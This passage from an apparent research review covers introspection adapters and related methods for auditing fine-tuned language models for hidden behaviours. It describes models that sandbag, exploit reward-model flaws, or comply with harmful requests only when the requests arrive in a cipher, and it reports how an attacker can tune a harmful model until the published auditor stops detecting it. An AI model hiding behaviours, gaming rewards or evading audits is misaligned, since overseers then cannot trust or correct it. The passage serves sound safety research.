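| Text completion, with prompts written by a helper model | The target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with the same help | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
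| Prefilling, with the same help | The target continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| None | The agent can only chat | 35.5% |
| Petri | The agent reads the results of another automated audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent compares normal answers with steered ones | 22.3% |

Text completion's best result is one point below the introspection adapter's. The two results come from different versions of the experiment, so they can't be used to tell which tool is better. But text completion is a serious competitor because it doesn't require training hundreds of models first.

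These prompting tools can reveal what a model was trained to do. When the agent had user sampling with a helper model, the model that favours Anthropic researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated different users, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. The tools' advantage mostly disappeared on the hardest targets, the conversation-trained models with KTO, where no tool in the later version beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

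Without the agent, the introspection adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. This is a lenient measure, because one correct description is enough even if most of the others are wrong. But the models had been trained specifically not to give such descriptions, and the adapter's training had included no models of this kind.

### Three other kinds of hidden behaviour

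Shenoy's team also tested models that differed from the training examples in other ways, including nine that answered harmful requests written in a cipher but behaved normally in plain text. An attacker might create such a model through a company's fine-tuning service, because the training data looks either harmless or unreadable. A language model summarised the introspection adapter's answers into five guesses, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. For seven of the nine ciphers, at least one run produced a correct guess. The correct guesses described the model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, but the adapter's answers never mentioned a cipher.

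An auditor would have to deal with false guesses even in some successful lists. In one, the first guess was that the model played down medical emergencies, which the team identifies as a common false report. The correct guess, that the model complied uncritically with requests, came second.

The second target was a copy of a model that Anthropic had built for a blind auditing game between four research teams. The copy had learned 52 behaviours that exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Across 100 questions, its answers disclosed 2 of these behaviours without the introspection adapter and 16 with it. One of the 16 had emerged without direct training. None of the answers mentioned that the behaviours served the common goal of getting a high reward-model score, which is what an auditor would most want to know. This test was harder than the adapter's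 training examples, most of which had only one main behaviour.

The third test used two sandbagging models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the introspection adapter, 33.0% of their answers reported some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The answers named the wrong subjects and passwords, apparently copied from the adapter's training examples. The team had no harmless Llama model for comparison and acknowledges that the adapter may have responded to something else the two models shared with its sandbagging examples. The result is a reason to investigate such a model further, but it doesn't establish that the model is sandbagging.

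The adapter can sometimes reveal a behaviour that was in the base model all along. For two AuditBench behaviours, the rates of correct answers were 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training, but 8% and 10% when it had been present throughout. Without the adapter, neither model revealed anything when questioned directly.

### What improves the reports

Larger models gave more accurate reports. In Qwen3 models with an adapter trained only through the first stage, the share of correct answers about new behaviours from familiar categories rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

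Variety in the training examples also helped, up to a point. On Qwen3-14B, going from one category of behaviour to seven raised correct answers on familiar categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench they rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. (These percentages are much lower than 59% partly because they count single answers, and the agent gets ten guesses after a long investigation.)

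The number of adapters in each category seems to matter less than the mix of categories. An introspection adapter for Llama trained on only 40% of the behaviours kept most of its performance on familiar categories and all of it on AuditBench. Including the benign roles, however, lowered correct answers about AuditBench's misaligned behaviours from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that training on a hundred harmless experts biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour.

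The introspection adapter can be very small. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter on a single layer reached 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on all layers, and a fixed vector added at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct answers. The team concludes that the information is already in the model's activations and that the adapter mostly helps it reach the output. This would fit the earlier finding that some fine-tuning adapters push activations in nearly the same direction on every text.

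The method still needs many training examples, and Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a way to get more with few resources in *WaXup*. They reused 520 of the published behaviour adapters for Qwen3-14B and found that an ordinary introspection adapter soon memorised which description went with which model. After 300 steps, it had seen each model about 18 times, and further training made it slightly worse on AuditBench.

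Their remedy is to merge pairs of behaviour adapters:

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two fine-tuned models and λ is between 0 and 1. The merge is task arithmetic with two coefficients that add up to 1. The merged model should show both behaviours to some degree, so a language model writes a description that covers both. When three-quarters of the training examples were merges, correct answers on AuditBench rose by 4.7 points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies an increase from about 15% to about 20%.

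Randomly varying the strength of each behaviour adapter didn't raise the best score, so the mixing seems to matter. But merging can't produce a behaviour that neither adapter contains. On document-trained models with KTO, the gain was only 0.36 points, and Boëlle and colleagues suspect that those models are too different from the training examples.

### Fluent reports that are wrong

Introspection adapters often report behaviours that a model does not have. Shenoy's team found this when they attached an adapter to models with none of the kinds of behaviour it was trained on, including the original base model. The false reports typically repeated behaviours from the adapter's training set. An auditor who reads that a model plays down fire risks cannot tell from the report alone whether it does.

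Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, measured the problem on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one clean control. They asked each model 100 questions, took five answers to each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one answer was right.

The published introspection adapter had an average hit rate of 39% across eight models. It scored 100% for a model that inserts French phrases after a French cue and for one that answers in the style of a computer terminal. It scored 0% for a model that switches entirely to French after a trigger, and close to zero for one that phrases everything as a request for cooperation. The two perfect scores may overstate how well the adapter works, because those behaviours were probably among its training examples. When Kutsyk and Zieliński changed only the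 LoRA settings used to train the model that inserts French phrases, the hit rate fell from nearly perfect to almost zero.

Across all eight models, 59% of the answers confidently described a behaviour the model didn't have. For the two models with scores near zero, at least 99% did. For the clean control, the right answer was that the model gives thorough replies. The control's hit rate fell from 55% without an adapter to 36% with the introspection adapter, and most of the wrong answers with the adapter described invented quirks.

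Kutsyk and Zieliński compared the introspection adapter with their own method, SAR, which trains a new reporting adapter for each model. They average the model's activations on its fine-tuning data, subtract the average on ordinary prompts, and train the reporting adapter to keep the resulting direction active while the model describes itself. A second direction stops the model from acting out the behaviour instead of describing it. SAR had an average hit rate of 66%, and 29% of its answers were invented. Independent raters found a smaller improvement, counting 1.3 to 1.7 times as many invented answers from the introspection adapter as from SAR.

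SAR needs the fine-tuning data, which few uploaders on Hugging Face identify, so it would suit a company checking its own model before release better than someone who has downloaded a stranger's adapter. Because 29% of answers are still invented, neither method is enough on its own to certify a model. A report is more useful as a lead, since it gives an auditor something specific to test.

### Flaws that nobody planted

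Nearly all these tests used models in which researchers had planted flaws, and planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely.

In August 2026, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They downloaded 213 adapters from Hugging Face for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. People had trained these for all sorts of purposes, and any effect on safety could be accidental. The researchers sent 1,523 prompts from four safety benchmarks to the base models and the adapted ones, and a judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. They grouped the prompts into 13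 categories and calculated a shift for each:

shift = average score with the adapter − average score of the base model

For example, if the average for cyberattacks rose by 0.5, from 1.4 to 1.9, the correct report would be that the model had become "slightly riskier". An average that moved by less than 0.08 in either direction counted as largely unchanged, and a shift of 0.6 or more counted as substantial.

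They also changed the design of the introspection adapter. Suppose a layer receives an input x. The base matrix produces W₀x, and the adapter under investigation adds an output Δh. An ordinary introspection adapter, with its own matrices A′ and B′, adds a third term:

output = W₀x + Δh + B′A′x

The third term depends only on x, so it can't respond directly to what the other adapter is adding at that layer. Yoshida's version, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA), receives the two signals through separate branches:

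output = W₀x + B′[A₁N(W₀x); A₂N(Δh)]

N rescales each signal, A₁ and A₂ compress the signals into two short lists of numbers, and the semicolon means the lists are joined end to end. B′ then turns the combined list back into an output. The investigated adapter's contribution therefore reaches later layers only through the new branch, which can learn to amplify the parts that matter for the report.

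The team trained both designs on nine categories and held out the other four (financial harm, sexual content, copyright infringement and political persuasion). The table shows how often each method correctly classified a model as having become safer, riskier or neither in the held-out categories. "New adapters" come from different uploaders and weren't used to train the method.

| Method | Qwen, familiar adapters | Qwen, new adapters | Gemma, familiar adapters | Gemma, new adapters |
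|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the commonest training answer | 43.7% | 48.4% | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| Ask the fine-tuned model alone | 26.7% | 22.3% | 23.2% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 64.8% | 45.0% | 64.7% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 62.1% | 47.0% | 60.9% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 66.9% | 56.3% | 61.2% | 51.9% |

DAIA beat the ordinary introspection adapter in all four columns, with its largest lead on new adapters. But when both the adapters and the categories were new, its accuracy on Gemma was less than a percentage point above always giving the same answer. In the same test, it scored 26.3 against the ordinary adapter's 36.7 on a measure that gives equal weight to safer, riskier and unchanged models. On Qwen, it led on that measure too, by 43.5 to 33.8. The test group was small, roughly a tenth of the 213 adapters.

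Separating the signals seems to help on Qwen. Feeding the sum of W₀x and Δh into both branches lowered the equal-weight score for the five finer labels from 32.5 to 17.5 on new adapters and categories.

The probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations, did better than DAIA on familiar Gemma adapters, so anyone who wants only a label may not need an introspection adapter. But a probe can't describe what changed. When Yoshida's team asked for reports of a few hundred words, both introspection designs did much better than the fine-tuned models alone, and DAIA did best in every comparison. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, compared these reports with summaries it had written itself, so the scores measure agreement with Luna's account of the changes. All the prompts came from benchmarks of harmful compliance, so the results don't cover other side effects such as flattery.

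### Publishing models with known flaws

This research relies on public collections of model organisms, which are deliberately flawed models used for testing. Shenoy's team put their behaviour adapters, introspection adapters and training data on Hugging Face. Sheshadri's team released the AuditBench models with their training data, the investigator agent and software for making more models. Yoshida and colleagues published their dataset. The personality adapters from *Open Character Training* could serve a similar purpose, since each comes with a written description of the intended behaviour.

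Making such a collection is expensive, and Shenoy and colleagues list cost among the main limits of their method. Sharing the collection saves others from repeating the work. Boëlle's team could test a new training method on 520 models without training any of them, and Kutsyk and Zieliński could measure false reports on the original adapters. The collection also records what each adapter was trained to do, which is information that adapters from strangers usually lack. An introspection adapter works with only one base model, so a public collection also saves effort for everyone who audits versions of that model.

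Some of the published adapters make a model give dangerous advice, and someone could attach one to a working chatbot. The added risk is probably small, because the behaviours are mostly crude, the files are labelled, and anyone able to run a 70-billion-parameter model could train something similar or download one of the many models that don't refuse requests. A large public collection could also lead researchers to build detectors that recognise these flaws but miss others, as the false reports copied from training examples suggest.

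Publishing the auditor carries a different risk, because an attacker can keep adjusting a harmful model until the auditor no longer reports the problem. In May 2026, Merrill and Medley made the published introspection adapter fail on seven of the published models (*Symmetry Defeats Auditing*). Defenders benefit from learning this before they rely on such a tool, but an attacker could do the same work in secret.

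Boëlle and colleagues mention that whoever certifies models could keep the introspection adapter private. An attacker would then find it harder to test a harmful model against the adapter in advance, though they could train a similar adapter from the public behaviour adapters. Keeping it private would also have prevented Kutsyk and Zieliński from measuring how often the adapter is wrong. A compromise would be to publish the flawed models and one version of the introspection adapter for research. Audits would use a second version, trained privately on examples that include some unpublished behaviours.
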